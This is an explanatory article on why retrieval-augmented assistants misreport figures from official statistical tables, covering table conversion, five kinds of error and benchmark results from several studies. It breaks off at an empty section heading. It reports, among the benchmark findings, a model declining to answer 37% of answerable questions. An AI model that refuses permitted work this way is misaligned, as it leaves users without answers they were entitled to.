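# Hallucinated figures in answers generated from retrieved statistical tables

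## How an assistant turns a statistical table into an answer

A statistical assistant is a program that answers questions about official figures, such as inflation, unemployment or the size of a harvest, in ordinary language. It usually works in two steps. In the first, retrieval, it searches a statistical office's tables and reports for the ones that probably contain the answer. In the second, generation, a large language model (a program that writes by predicting likely next pieces of text) composes a reply from the question and the search results. Engineers call the combination retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

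Language models sometimes hallucinate, producing statements that sound plausible but have no support. Retrieval helps because the model no longer has to answer from memory alone. But *LLMs and RAG foundations*, course material from the Data Science Campus of Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS), warns that an answer built on retrieved material can still be wrong because the search found the wrong evidence, the model misinterpreted the source, or the source itself was incomplete or ambiguous. Misinterpretation is the awkward case, because the figure in the reply is wrong even though the search found the right table.

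### What a statistical table holds

Statistics Canada's *Production and value of maple products* (Table 32-10-0354, 2025), which is updated once a year, is a small, simple example. *The StatCan Dialogue Dataset* (Lu, Reddy and de Vries, 2023) includes its full description. The table has two dimensions, which are the categories used to divide the numbers. Geography has five members: Canada, Nova Scotia, New Brunswick, Quebec and Ontario. Maple products has ten, including production of maple syrup, value of maple syrup and production of maple taffy. Tables often have a separate column for each measure, the thing being counted. Here the measures are part of a dimension, so quantities and dollar values appear in the same column and can be distinguished only by the label beside each number.

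Statistics Canada stores the full table in long form, with a row for every combination of members. The copy that Lu and colleagues used covers the 97 years from 1924 to 2020, so five places and ten product lines make up to 4,850 rows. Some combinations have no value because only Quebec and Nova Scotia report taffy, Quebec since 1965 and Nova Scotia since 1983. A visitor to the website normally sees a small part of the table, with some members as rows, some as columns and many left out.

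Much of the information needed to interpret a number is outside its cell, in headings and footnotes. Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada, the federal farm department, reprints the table's recent values and lists Quebec's gross value for 2025 as 750,000. The heading gives the unit as thousands of Canadian dollars, so the amount is $750 million. National production in 2025 came to 18.9 million gallons of "maple syrup", but only a footnote explains that this total includes taffy, sugar and maple butter, which the office converts into a syrup equivalent.

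Some cells hold no number. For Nova Scotia in 2022 and 2023, the production cells contain an F and the value cells contain two dots. Statistics Canada's *Standard table symbols* defines F as a figure too unreliable to publish, two dots as one that is not available for that period, and x as one that the office suppresses to protect respondents' confidentiality. Other symbols accompany a number, such as p for preliminary and r for revised. ONS's *Glossary* classes this kind of status, along with the unit, as an attribute, which a reader needs to interpret the value. The symbols are easy to overlook. Anyone can subtract the other three provinces from the national production total for 2022 and get 330,495 kilograms for Nova Scotia, but Statistics Canada left that figure out because it considered it too unreliable.

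Each value also belongs to a reference period, the stretch of time it describes, and to an edition of the table. Offices revise figures to include late reports or correct mistakes. Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada's *Statistical overview of the Canadian maple industry, 2024* gave Quebec's gross value for 2024 as 750,000. The next year's edition changed the 2024 value to 794,100 and gave 750,000 as the value for 2025.

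Statistical offices often publish monthly and quarterly figures in two versions, raw and seasonally adjusted, a complication that doesn't arise with the annual maple table. Shops sell more every December and builders hire every spring, so statisticians estimate these regular swings from past years and remove them to produce the adjusted series. Statistics Canada's *Seasonal adjustment* (2026) describes a hypothetical industry in which raw employment falls from 6,200 to 5,400 between two months, a loss of 800 jobs. Adjusted employment falls from 7,200 to 6,800, a loss of 400, because the usual seasonal pattern accounts for the other 400. The raw series counts the people actually working, while the adjusted series is better for judging whether conditions are getting worse. The two can even move in opposite directions, so "employment rose" and "employment fell" can both be accurate for the same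 month.

Lu and colleagues counted 5,907 tables on Statistics Canada's site. There are so many because the agency runs hundreds of surveys, each survey can feed more than one table, and a single table that crossed every category with every other would be enormous and mostly empty. Definitions also differ between tables. *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (Lageweg, Goes and colleagues, 2026) describes the catalogue of Statistics Netherlands, where "green energy" can include biomass in one table and exclude it in another, and where the widest tables have more than 1,200 columns. A user has to know what data exist, where they are and how the office has structured them before looking anything up.

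That is a lot to ask of a citizen with one question, which is why offices are interested in assistants. Statistics Canada already employs agents to help visitors by live chat. Lu and colleagues, who used these chats to test search and reply-writing models, obtained 25,397 conversations from two years. In 4,468 of them, the agent sent the visitor a link to a data table. The visitor then usually had to read the number from the table, whereas an assistant that answers in sentences does that too.

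### One question through the pipeline

The following table is fictional. It has two measures (the number of unemployed people and the unemployment rate) and two dimensions (region and quarter).

| Region | Unemployed, Q1 2026 (thousands) | Unemployed, Q2 2026 (thousands) | Unemployment rate, Q1 2026 | Unemployment rate, Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 48.2 | 51.6 | 6.1% | 6.5% |
| South | 84.0 | 79.8 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
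| Country | 132.2 | 131.4 | 4.7% | 4.7% |

Footnote: Q2 figures are provisional.

Suppose someone asks, "What is unemployment in the North?" without specifying a quarter or whether they want the number of unemployed people or the unemployment rate. The assistant receives only that sentence, and four cells in the North's row could answer it. Most people would probably want the latest rate, but the assistant has to guess that or ask.

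Data Science Campus' *StatsChat overview* describes StatsChat, a prototype that answers questions from the reports of the Kenya National Bureau of Statistics. Before anyone asks a question, the system downloads the reports, converts the PDFs into machine-readable text, and cuts the text into short passages called chunks. It then computes an embedding for each chunk. An embedding is a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Finally, the system builds a search index over the embeddings.

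Retrieval compares the question with the index and returns a ranked list of chunks, or of whole tables in systems that search for tables, usually with a relevance score for each. Researchers grade this step by recall at k, the share of questions for which the right table is among the first k results. For the fictional question, retrieval succeeds if the list includes the unemployment table above and not just next year's edition or a table about a different North.

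A language model takes in a sequence of text, so an assistant has to convert a table, with its headings, symbols and notes, into lines of text. StatsChat does this in advance, when it converts the PDFs, while a system that searches for whole tables can do it after retrieval. The North's row might become `North | 48.2 | 51.6 | 6.1% | 6.5%`. A person reading the original table can look up from 51.6 to its heading, but in the text the headings are on an earlier line, and matching a figure to its heading depends on counting positions.

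Conversion can lose parts of a table. On a web page, Statistics Canada puts the r for "revised" in the same cell as the number, but in a downloadable file the symbol may be in a separate column, and a converter that keeps only the values column loses it. Splitting a table into chunks can also separate a footnote from its row. The search models that Lu and colleagues trained accepted at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of table description, and even the small maple table's description exceeded that limit. Current models accept far more text, so this loss is avoidable, except in a system that still searches and passes on short chunks.

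Codes make a table harder to interpret. A row in one of Lageweg and colleagues' Dutch education tables consists of A025301, A041907, 2022SJ00 and 98213. The last item is a number of pupils, and A041907 stands for schools with 101 to 201 pupils, but a reader can learn this only from a separate file of definitions. The model has to guess what the codes mean unless the converter or another component supplies the labels.

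The model takes in the question, the converted text and usually some instructions from the developer, and generates a sentence. It writes the digits of a figure the same way it writes the words around them, one token after another, and no separate operation copies the cell. (Some systems avoid this by having the model write a database query, which returns the stored value exactly.) If the model writes "6.5%", it has in effect picked a row, a measure and a quarter and reproduced the value there, without leaving a record of those choices.

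In the last stage, the system displays the generated sentence on a screen, along with whatever it kept from retrieval. Data Science Campus' *Week 4* (2026), a slide deck from the StatsChat course, gives an example. Asked about Kenya's annual inflation in March 2026, the system returns an answer of 4.4% and a reference, which consists of a passage from the bureau's price bulletin with its title, source, period and score. The reader can use the reference to check whether 4.4% is the annual rate or the monthly one. But the reference is a chunk that the search found, so it is evidence of what went into the model, and the system could display a wrong figure above it in the same way.

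### Five kinds of wrong answer

A good reply to the fictional question would be: "The unemployment rate in the North was 6.5% in the second quarter of 2026. This figure is provisional." The reply is good because it has answer fidelity, which means that every figure in it has the value, unit, place, period and definition given in the retrieved table. A footnote that qualifies a figure counts as part of its definition. Fidelity can fail in five ways even when the model is given the right table.

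| Kind of error | Example of a wrong answer | What the table contains |
|---|---|---|
| Misattributed | The unemployment rate in the North is 4.0%. | 4.0% is the South's rate in Q2 |
| Altered | The unemployment rate in the North is 6.4%. | 6.5% |
| Invented | Youth unemployment in the North is 14.2%. | No figures by age |
| Miscalculated | The number of unemployed people in the North rose by 6.6% in Q2. | 48.2 and 51.6 thousand, a rise of 7.1% |
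| Stripped of context | The unemployment rate in the North was 6.5% in Q2 2026. | 6.5%, provisional |

A misattributed figure is an official number that the answer attaches to the wrong item. Somebody who checks the answer by searching the table for "4.0%" will find it and may well be satisfied. The same search finds neither 6.4% nor 14.2%, so it can't distinguish an altered figure from an invented one. The difference is whether the table has a cell for that quantity. The 6.4% is altered, because the table does give the North's rate and the model got a digit wrong. The 14.2% is invented, because the table has no cell for young people, and the model should have said so.

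The miscalculated answer comes from using the right cells but dividing by the wrong one. The number of unemployed people in the North rose by 3.4 thousand, from 48.2 thousand to 51.6 thousand. The percentage change is the increase divided by the starting value, 3.4 / 48.2 = 7.1%. Dividing by the later value instead gives 6.6%. Both percentages are derived figures, which means they are computed from table cells. Neither appears in the table, so a reader can't check them by looking them up.

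There is a case for counting an answer that omits the "provisional" footnote as an error, although its digits are all correct and one could argue that it's barely an error. The footnote prepares readers for a revision. If the office later revises 6.5% to 6.2%, a reader who didn't see the footnote may conclude that the office got it wrong, or go on quoting 6.5%.

All five are failures of generation or of the conversion that prepared its input, but an answer can also be wrong because the published table is wrong. Statistics Canada announced a maple harvest of 18.8 million gallons on 11 December 2025. Five days later it changed the total to 18.9 million and cut Quebec's share from 90.4% to 90.0%, according to the correction notice in *Maple products, 2025* (2025). An assistant that repeated 18.8 million on 12 December would have been faithful to the table but wrong, and a better language model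 would not have prevented the error. An assistant still using the old text in January would also be faithful to its copy, but refreshing the index would fix that error.

The retriever can also return the wrong table. For example, a user might ask for the North's current unemployment rate, and the retriever might return the 2025 edition of the table, which lists 5.8%. If the model copies that figure correctly, its answer is faithful to the table but doesn't give the user the current rate.

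Retrieval and generation failures are hard to tell apart from the answer alone. A wrong answer of 4.0% could come from a model that read the row below the correct one, or from a retriever that returned a table covering only the South. Measuring how often generation fails requires giving the model the correct table and counting the errors that remain.

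## How often the answer is wrong when the right data was found

An assistant can arrive at a correct figure in two ways. Usually the search finds the right table and the model reports it correctly. Sometimes the search fails but the answer is right anyway, because the model remembers the figure from its training or because another table happens to contain it. The chance of a correct answer is the sum of the two:

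P(correct) = P(found) × P(correct given found) + P(not found) × P(correct given not found)

P(found) is recall at k, where k is the number of tables the system passes to the model. P(correct given found) is the part that depends on generation.

Suppose the search finds the right table for 90% of questions and the model answers 85% of those correctly. If the model never answers correctly without the table, 76.5% of all answers are correct (0.90 × 0.85). If it answers correctly without the table 5% of the time, that adds 0.5 percentage points (0.10 × 0.05), for a total of 77%. Correct answers without the table add more for figures that appear all over the web, such as a country's population.

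In the simpler case, 23.5 of every 100 answers are wrong. Ten are wrong because the search failed, and 13.5 because the model made an error despite having the right table. A perfect search would still leave 15 wrong answers in every 100. Generation errors would rise from 13.5 to 15 because the model would now receive the right table for the ten questions where the search used to fail, and it would get 15% of those wrong too.

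A given-table test, which skips the search and gives the model the right table, estimates P(correct given found). Papers on machine learning often call this the oracle setting. The result depends on what the researchers provide, since a small table is easier to read than a whole report. It also depends on whether they require an exact match or allow rounding, whether they check the unit, and how they count refusals. A refusal isn't a correct answer, so it lowers the estimate, but it does much less harm than a wrong figure.

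### Search and reply scores from Statistics Canada's chats

Lu and colleagues made an early attempt to score models on both finding the right table of official statistics and writing a reply. They built two tasks from the Statistics Canada chats, held in English and French between March 2019 and March 2021, in which an agent sent a link to a table. In the first task, a model reads the conversation before the link and has to pick the agent's table from more than 5,000. In the second, a model reads the conversation so far and writes the agent's next message.

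Real conversations are messier than questions written for a test. In one, a visitor's first message asked for quarterly GDP growth for Canada, housing starts in British Columbia and the price of oil. The agent asked what housing starts were, and the visitor explained that they are new residential construction projects begun in a particular month. The agent then offered a table of building permits. For the oil price, the agent sent retail petrol prices and then a table of retail prices for food and other products. The search task treats the building permits table as the right answer because the agent sent it, so a model that found a table of housing starts would be marked wrong.

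The best search models compared an embedding of the conversation with an embedding of each table's description. On the English test set, they ranked the agent's table first for about 14% to 16% of links, depending on how much of the description they used, and in the top 20 for a little over half. Keyword search ranked it first for 0.3% of links. To make the test realistic, Lu and colleagues used the most recent six months of chats. Of the 388 tables that agents sent in that period, 145 had never appeared in the training conversations.

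For the writing task, the researchers trained T5, a language model that Google released in 2019. In turns where an agent had shared a table, T5's message contained the table's exact title in 6.96% of cases when the model was given only the conversation, 7.99% when it was also given the title that the search ranked first, and 10.82% when it was given the top five titles.

The search model that supplied those titles had a recall at 1 of 15.7%. Dividing 7.99 by 15.7 gives about half, but this isn't how often T5 used the right table when the search had found it, because the two scores come from different samples. The search task has one item for each different table that an agent sent in a conversation, while the title score covers every turn in which an agent shared a table. T5 also scored nearly 7% without search results, because it had memorized some titles from its training conversations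 and agents often sent the same few tables (six made up 13.4% of the total). Finally, T5 had to judge whether to send a table at that moment. Agents did so in only 23.4% of turns, so T5 could lose a point by asking a sensible question instead.

None of these scores measures whether the statistical figures were right, because a message with the right title counted as correct whatever numbers it contained. Lu and colleagues warn that using their task to build a virtual assistant would risk hallucination, but they didn't measure how often T5 made things up. So the dataset is good evidence that models of the time had difficulty finding a table from a real conversation, but it can't supply the second factor in the formula.

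### A test that measures every part of the formula

Strich, Isgorur and colleagues (2025) measured each factor on the same questions in *T²-RAGBench*. Their benchmark has 23,088 questions about 7,318 passages from companies' financial reports. A typical passage is about 900 tokens long and contains a table and some of the surrounding text. Every answer is a number. Some can be copied from the passage, and others must be calculated, such as the percentage change in a company's revenue.

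The researchers tested two openly available models, Llama 3.3 70B and QwQ-32B. With no passage, the models answered about 5% of the questions correctly. When a search supplied three passages, they answered 41% correctly with the best method. When the researchers supplied the right passage, Llama answered 72.7% correctly and QwQ 73.7%, so both models were wrong on more than a quarter of the questions even with the necessary information.

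The scores behind these averages vary somewhat. The benchmark combines three older collections of questions, and on one of them QwQ scored 85.4% with the right passage, while Llama scored only 75.8%. A given-table score applies to a particular model and set of questions, so an office can't assume it will carry over to its own tables.

The scoring was lenient in ways that matter for official statistics. An answer counted as correct if it was within 1% of the true value, ignoring the sign and the power of ten. Strich and colleagues wanted to avoid penalizing models for rounding or for writing 12.5 in place of 0.125. But an answer of 750 thousand dollars would also pass when the true value was 750 million, and a 3% fall would pass for a 3% rise. In the fictional unemployment table from earlier, 51.5 thousand would pass for 51.6 thousand. A statistical office would count all three as errors,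 so its error rate on the same answers would be at least as high.

The researchers examined 1,583 of Llama's errors by hand, about a quarter of those it made with the right passage. Most were arithmetic mistakes, values taken from the wrong row or column, or needless calculations where the passage already stated the answer. In one case the model had to subtract 176,675 from 196,545. It returned 19,670 instead of 19,870, an error of just over 1%, which narrowly failed the scoring rule. Because the model was instructed to do the arithmetic itself, a system with a calculator would avoid some of these errors.

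Other errors came from flaws in the benchmark. Around 5% of all errors came from original questions that were unclear or impossible to answer, and another 6% came from the researchers' rewording of questions, which sometimes turned a request for an amount into a request for a percentage. Together these make up about 11% of the errors, or 3 percentage points of Llama's 27.3% error rate. Without them, the model would still have been wrong about a quarter of the time.

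The questions had to be reworded because the older collections assume the reader has the page open. "What was the Accrued compensation and employee benefits in 2018?" has a different answer for every company. In a sample that financial experts checked, only 11.8% of the original questions had a single answer without the page. Strich and colleagues had a language model add details such as the company's name and the exact date, which raised the share to 93%. Visitors to a statistical office often write underspecified questions too, such as "What is unemployment in the North?", so a test with fully specified questions leaves out the errors that come from guessing what the user meant.

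The benchmark includes all three conditions, so we can check how well the formula works. The table below uses Llama's results. The predictions assume Llama is right 72.7% of the time when the correct passage is among the three it receives and 5.1% of the time otherwise.

| Search method and what the model received | Right passage in top three | Correct answers, predicted | Correct answers, observed |
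|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search, full passages | 39.8% | 32.0% | 35.8% |
| Embedding and keyword search, full passages | 49.4% | 38.5% | 40.9% |
| Search over summaries, full passages | 46.3% | 36.4% | 39.5% |
| Search over summaries, summaries only | 46.4% | 36.5% | 22.2% |

The first three predictions are close, but each is 2 to 4 points too low. One possible reason is that companies print last year's figures beside this year's, so the next year's report may contain the answer even though the benchmark counts it as the wrong document. Another is that questions with easy-to-find documents may also be easier to answer. Either would make a real system do slightly better than the formula predicts.

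In the last row, the search found the right passage as often as in the row above, but the system gave the model a summary of the passage, and the share of correct answers fell from 39.5% to 22.2%. Strich and colleagues explain that the summaries left out information needed for the answers. A recall score would not show this problem, because it only measures whether the search found the right passage.

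Search caused more errors than generation in this benchmark. With the best method, 59.1% of Llama's answers were wrong. By the formula, about 13.5 of those points came from questions where the model had the right passage (49.4% × 27.3%). If a better search found the right passage 90% of the time and the model stayed the same, that share would rise to about 24.6 points, and generation would cause most of the errors.

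### One question about British GDP

Company reports resemble statistical tables, but an office will want evidence about official figures. The Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025) describes a small trial by two data scientists, Jaan Nellis and Peter Furness. In June 2025 they asked a range of chatbots and search tools for the percentage change in UK GDP, quarter by quarter, for 1973. They chose such an old series because they expected only a few specialist sites to have it. These are some of the answers, in per cent:

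| Source | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS, current page | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Gemini | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| ChatGPT | 5.0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Microsoft Copilot, first attempt | 5.3 | 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| DeepSeek | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Summary on Google's results page | 9.6 | 6.5 | 3.4 or 5.8 | 13.2 or 3.7 |
| Llama, offline, first run | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.7 | 0.6 |

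Copilot got all four right on its second attempt. Llama, which had no web access, gave a different set of numbers in each of four runs. For an obscure series like this one, a model that doesn't find the data has almost no chance of answering correctly.

ChatGPT's answer was wrong, but it seems to have correctly copied the older ONS page that its reference led to. That page was still online, although ONS had since changed the figures for the first two quarters by 0.1 points each, so the error probably came from the search. Nellis and Furness suspected that Copilot's first attempt also came from an outdated page. It can't have been the same page, because Copilot's figures differ from ONS's current ones in all four quarters, not just the first two.

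Google's search summary looks like the opposite case. The correct ONS page was the first link in the results, yet the summary's figures were nowhere near those on the page. Compounding ONS's four quarterly changes gives 1.049 × 1.002 × 0.991 × 0.996 = 1.037, so GDP in the fourth quarter of 1973 was 3.7% higher than a year earlier. The summary gave 3.7% as one of its two values for that quarter, so Google's model was probably reporting growth since the same quarter of the previous year, at least in part, when the question was about growth since the previous quarter. The 3.7% would then be a real statistic, but for a different measure of growth. However, "quarter by quarter" is loose wording, and someone could read it as a request for one annual growth rate per quarter.

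Even so, this example doesn't clearly show generation failing with the right data. Google shows a ranked list of links and a written summary on the same page, but the summary may have used text from other sites. Nellis and Furness could see only the output.

Claude's result raises a similar difficulty. Claude listed the correct ONS page as its first source but declined to answer. The page offers annual and quarterly versions of the series, and the link opened the annual one, so the model may never have received the quarterly figures. A test shouldn't count the data as found when the model reaches the right page unless the needed cells are in the text it reads.

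The Market Research Society report puts most of the blame on search, because ONS was often not the top result, ONS itself had two pages with different values for the same series, and a model without a source can only guess. It favours StatGPT, an assistant from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in which the model writes a database query. This explanation fits ChatGPT and the offline models well, but it fits Google's summary less well, since better search wouldn't help a model that confuses two growth rates. One question with a few attempts per tool is also too small a test to give an error rate, though it can show that an error happens.

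### The IMF's test of growth figures

The IMF tested a larger request. Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) report in *StatGPT* that general-purpose chatbots often give plausible but wrong figures for official statistics. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist, the researchers' main experiment was to ask ChatGPT for a table of annual economic growth rates for the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, from 2018 to 2025, which is 56 figures in all. They asked for the figures from the latest issue of the World Economic Outlook, the IMF's regular report on the world economy.

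The researchers entered this prompt 25 times under three conditions:

| Condition | Prompts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | 10 | 34% |
| Separate conversations | 10 | 17% |
| Same conversation, with the latest World Economic Outlook loaded | 5 | 14% |

The percentages are almost certainly shares of individual figures rather than whole replies. If the researchers had marked each reply right or wrong, ten replies could only have produced multiples of 10%, and five replies multiples of 20%. As shares of figures, 34% would be about 190 of 560, 17% about 95 of 560, and 14% about 39 of 280.

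On that reading, ChatGPT did very badly, but it's hard to say at which step. In the first two conditions, the model had to get the data from the web or from memory, so the scores combine search and generation. The third condition is closer to a given-table test, and surprisingly, loading the source didn't help at all. But the World Economic Outlook is a long report with many tables, and the model still had to find the right ones. The 14% is an upper limit on the product of P(found) and P(correct given found). A model could get that score by nearly always picking the wrong table and copying it perfectly, or by picking the right table and garbling the figures.

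The repetition also makes the sample smaller than it seems. Within a conversation, ChatGPT's input includes its earlier replies, and it may copy them, mistakes included. The 34% and 14% figures each come from a single conversation. The ten separate conversations are better evidence, and the gap between 17% and 14% is too small to conclude that loading the report makes answers worse.

Some of the wrong figures may have been real ones from an earlier issue. The IMF updates its estimates regularly, so a model that copied last year's report would get many cells slightly wrong. This would still be an error, since the prompt specified the latest issue, but it would need a different fix from an invented growth rate.

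Neither the IMF's summary nor Conversable Economist identifies the version of ChatGPT, so the result is hard to apply to current products. Versions released a year apart can differ enormously, and only some search the web by default. StatGPT is also a project of the IMF's Statistics Department, and the paper argues that offices should adopt its approach. A developer comparing a rival with its own product has little incentive to help the rival do well, for instance by uploading only the relevant table. That is no reason to dismiss the numbers, and anyone can repeat the experiment by typing the same prompt. Conversable Economist notes that the paper recommends a series of prompts that leads the chatbot first to the right dataset and then to the figure, which implies that a more careful user would get better answers.

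An earlier example from the same project appears in Tebrake's (2025) slides, *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT*, in which a chatbot answered a question about debt with 117.1. The October 2024 World Economic Outlook listed 123.256 for gross debt, which is everything the government owes, and 97.594 for net debt, which subtracts some of the financial assets it holds. The answer lies between the two, so a user who roughly remembered either number might accept it. It matches neither figure, so the error isn't a simple mix-up of gross and net.

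### Newer models and longer answers

Llama 3.3 came out in December 2024 and QwQ-32B in March 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 are far stronger than either. Copying one clearly labelled cell is also easier than most of the tasks Strich and colleagues set. A current model's error rate on a simple lookup is therefore probably much lower than one in four when it has the right table. In *How Effectively Can Current LLMs Analyze Macrofinancial Issues?* (2026), advanced GPT models agreed with economists on 76% to 81% of yes-or-no questions about IMF staff reports from 2024, but this result doesn't help estimate the lookup error rate because the questions called for judgements about the reports rather than figures.

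How low the error rate needs to be depends on how many figures people ask for. Suppose a model reports each figure correctly 99% of the time. Someone who asks for one unemployment rate has a 1% chance of a wrong answer. Someone who asks for the IMF's table of 56 growth rates needs all of them to be right, and if the errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.99 multiplied by itself 56 times:

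0.99^56 ≈ 0.57

So 43% of such tables would contain at least one wrong figure. If 99.9% of figures were correct, the share of tables with no errors would rise to about 95%. The same arithmetic applies to derived figures such as a percentage change, which is wrong if either of the two cells used to calculate it is wrong.

Errors in a real table are often not independent. A model that mistakes one column heading for another may get a whole column wrong in one table and make no errors in the others. In the extreme case, where errors always occur together, a model with 99% of its figures correct would produce 99 perfect tables for every one that is wrong throughout. The average error rate is the same as with independent errors, but far fewer users receive a bad table, and the bad one may be easier to notice. A test of longer answers should therefore report both the share of answers with no wrong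 figures and the share of figures that are correct. The IMF's percentages seem to be shares of correct figures, and they can't be converted into the share of error-free answers without knowing how the errors were spread over the 25 replies.

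## Reading the wrong cell, unit or period

A model that mistakes one column for another reports real official numbers under the wrong labels. The mistake is easy to make because the text version of a table usually gives the column headings only once, some way above most of the numbers.

### From a grid to a line of text

The most common format for converting tables to text, according to the survey *Toward Real-World Table Agents* (2025), is Markdown, a light notation that separates cells with vertical bars. In Markdown, the fictional unemployment table looks like this:

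```
| Region | Unemployed, Q1 2026 (thousands) | Unemployed, Q2 2026 (thousands) | Unemployment rate, Q1 2026 | Unemployment rate, Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 48.2 | 51.6 | 6.1% | 6.5% |
| South | 84.0 | 79.8 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| Country | 132.2 | 131.4 | 4.7% | 4.7% |

Q2 figures are provisional.
```

Each number is on the same line as its region, but the measure, the quarter and the word "thousands" are only in the top line. A converter could instead write one sentence per cell. These are the four for the South:

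```
The number of unemployed people in the South in Q1 2026 was 84.0 thousand.
The number of unemployed people in the South in Q2 2026 was 79.8 thousand (provisional).
The unemployment rate in the South in Q1 2026 was 4.2%.
The unemployment rate in the South in Q2 2026 was 4.0% (provisional).
```

Now every number is next to its place, period, measure, unit and status, and any line would still make sense on its own. But Statistics Canada's maple table has up to 4,850 values, so writing it this way would take thousands of sentences that differ by a word or two. *Innovative tokenisation of structured data for LLM training* (2025) notes that a similar method, writing "column: value" pairs, is repetitive and can lose the table's overall structure.

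For a short table that the model sees whole, format matters little. In *TABQAWORLD* (2026), models did slightly better with JSON, which repeats the column names in every row, than with Markdown, which gives them once. In *TeleTables* (2026), a test on telecommunications tables, Qwen2.5-32B scored 85.6% with HTML and 83.6% with JSON or Markdown. *LTEM* (Kim, Kang and Jung, 2026) compared six formats on 1,089 artificial tables, using five models that included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Five of the formats averaged between 80.8% and 81.3%, while LaTeX averaged 77.7%, largely because one model handled it badly.

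### Merged headings

Published tables often have two rows of headings, with a cell in the upper row spanning several columns. Markdown has no notation for a merged cell, so a converter may leave the rest of the span blank:

```
| Region | Unemployed (thousands) | | Unemployment rate | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
| North | 48.2 | 51.6 | 6.1% | 6.5% |
```

Two columns now have the heading "Q2 2026", and the cell above each is blank. The model has to infer that a blank means "same as the cell to the left". The percent signs help here, but if the upper headings were "men" and "women", nothing in the cells would distinguish the columns.

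Kim and colleagues found that accuracy with Markdown was 84.5% for tables with a simple heading row, 78.7% for tables with merged cells and 73.5% for tables with nested headings. Markdown does not seem to explain the drop, because a format the researchers designed to record exactly which cells are merged scored almost the same (84.7%, 79.1% and 73.7%). The width of the tables may matter as much as their headings. The harder tables were wider, with an average of 6.7 columns for nested headings against 3.3 for simple ones, and a further group that combined nested headings with separate sections but averaged only 4.2 columns scored 85.8%.

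The models did much worse on real tables than on artificial ones. When the researchers compared only the numbers in the answers and allowed a small tolerance, the models scored 94.5% on artificial tables in Markdown and 51.5% on 515 tables from Wikipedia and statistical reports. The score on artificial tables is inflated because the researchers had kept only questions on which two small models agreed with the expected answer. The score on real tables is more worrying for a statistical office, although some of those questions need more than a lookup.

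*LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) also tests merged cells, in conditions closer to those of a working assistant. It tested 15 models on questions that each came with at least eight documents in random order, with relevant documents of about 512 tokens mixed with similar but irrelevant ones. The companies and products were fictional, so the models couldn't answer from memory. Of the 114 questions, 54 tested whether a model could combine documents, reason, interpret equivalent expressions or read tables. The other 60 had missing, contradictory or incomplete evidence, to test whether the model would decline to answer. The questions were in Japanese, with an English translation, and GPT-4.1 marked the answers.

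GPT-5 had the best overall score, 87.2%. On table questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 87.1% in Japanese and 90.3% in English, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 67.7% and 51.6%. Claude declined 37% of the answerable questions in English, which probably explains part of its low scores. Most models could read simple tables but struggled with merged cells, especially the smaller models. Itai and colleagues don't give a separate score for merged cells, and the table scores are all multiples of 1/31, which suggests the whole category had only 31 questions. The finding about merged cells therefore probably rests on a handful of questions, and newer models may do better.

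### Tables cut into pieces

A system that searches short chunks has to split long tables, and every piece after the first can lose its headings. *LIT-RAGBench* split tables longer than 512 tokens, and nearly all the models then failed to extract the data, even though the researchers had copied the headings into every piece. The researchers had also shuffled the pieces, and they suspect that the models no longer recognized them as one table. The models often declined to answer, which is at least safer than guessing.

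Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026), in *Beyond Top-K*, measured how often cutting separates a number from its labels. They used a 780-page report on the finances of the Indian state of Gujarat, in which 86.8% of the lines are table rows. Amounts are in lakh (hundreds of thousands of rupees) or crore (tens of millions), and the heading that gives the unit is typically 13 lines above the figure, and in one case 143. The researchers cut the report at fixed lengths, then tried again with a program that looks back up to 200 lines for the headings and copies them into each piece. The table shows the share of pieces containing figures that had no unit or no fiscal year:

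| Length of piece (characters) | No unit, plain cut | No unit, headings copied | No year, plain cut | No year, headings copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 67.4% | 14.7% | 73.8% | 30.1% |
| 2,000 | 18.0% | 0.3% | 45.9% | 28.9% |
| 4,000 | 5.4% | 0.4% | 40.5% | 27.2% |

Copying headings almost eliminates missing units in 2,000-character pieces, but more than a quarter of the pieces still lack a year. Some tables in the report give the year once and then run for many pages. Tamang and colleagues conclude that no way of cutting the report in advance would solve this. That seems too pessimistic for a statistical office, which has the year in its own database and can attach it to every piece. The table shows how often labels are missing, but the researchers didn't measure how many wrong answers the copied headings prevent. A model given a figure without a unit may still guess correctly or decline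 to answer.

Another remedy is to store every row together with its column names. Guttal, Magotra and colleagues (2026) did this in *Structure-Aware Chunking for Tabular Data in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, splitting tables only at the boundaries between rows and fields. In keyword search, the share of questions for which the right piece came first rose from 36.6% to 75.4%. This gain in retrieval doesn't show how much better a model reads the piece it receives.

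### Rows and tables that look alike

Neighbouring rows in an official table may differ by only a word or a digit, such as "unemployed, aged 15 to 24" and "unemployed, aged 15 to 29". Values from the wrong row or column were among the most common errors that Strich and colleagues found when they checked Llama's answers by hand. Last year's edition of a table can also have the same title, headings and regions as this year's, and a search for one will often return both.

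*Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a Qwen model with 209 questions and 637 tables. For each question, the researchers made near-copies of the right table that lacked the answer. When given only the right table, the model scored 0.755 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives partial credit. When a search returned five tables including the right one, the researchers estimate that the model scored only about two-thirds as high. When the search returned only the right table, the model did about as well as when it was given that table directly.

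This complicates the formula from the previous section, because passing more tables to the model raises P(found) but can lower P(correct given found). The extra tables are often the ones most easily confused with the right one. Tian and colleagues built their near-copies to be difficult, so the loss may be smaller elsewhere, although statistical offices also produce near-copies whenever they publish a new edition.

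### Units and periods

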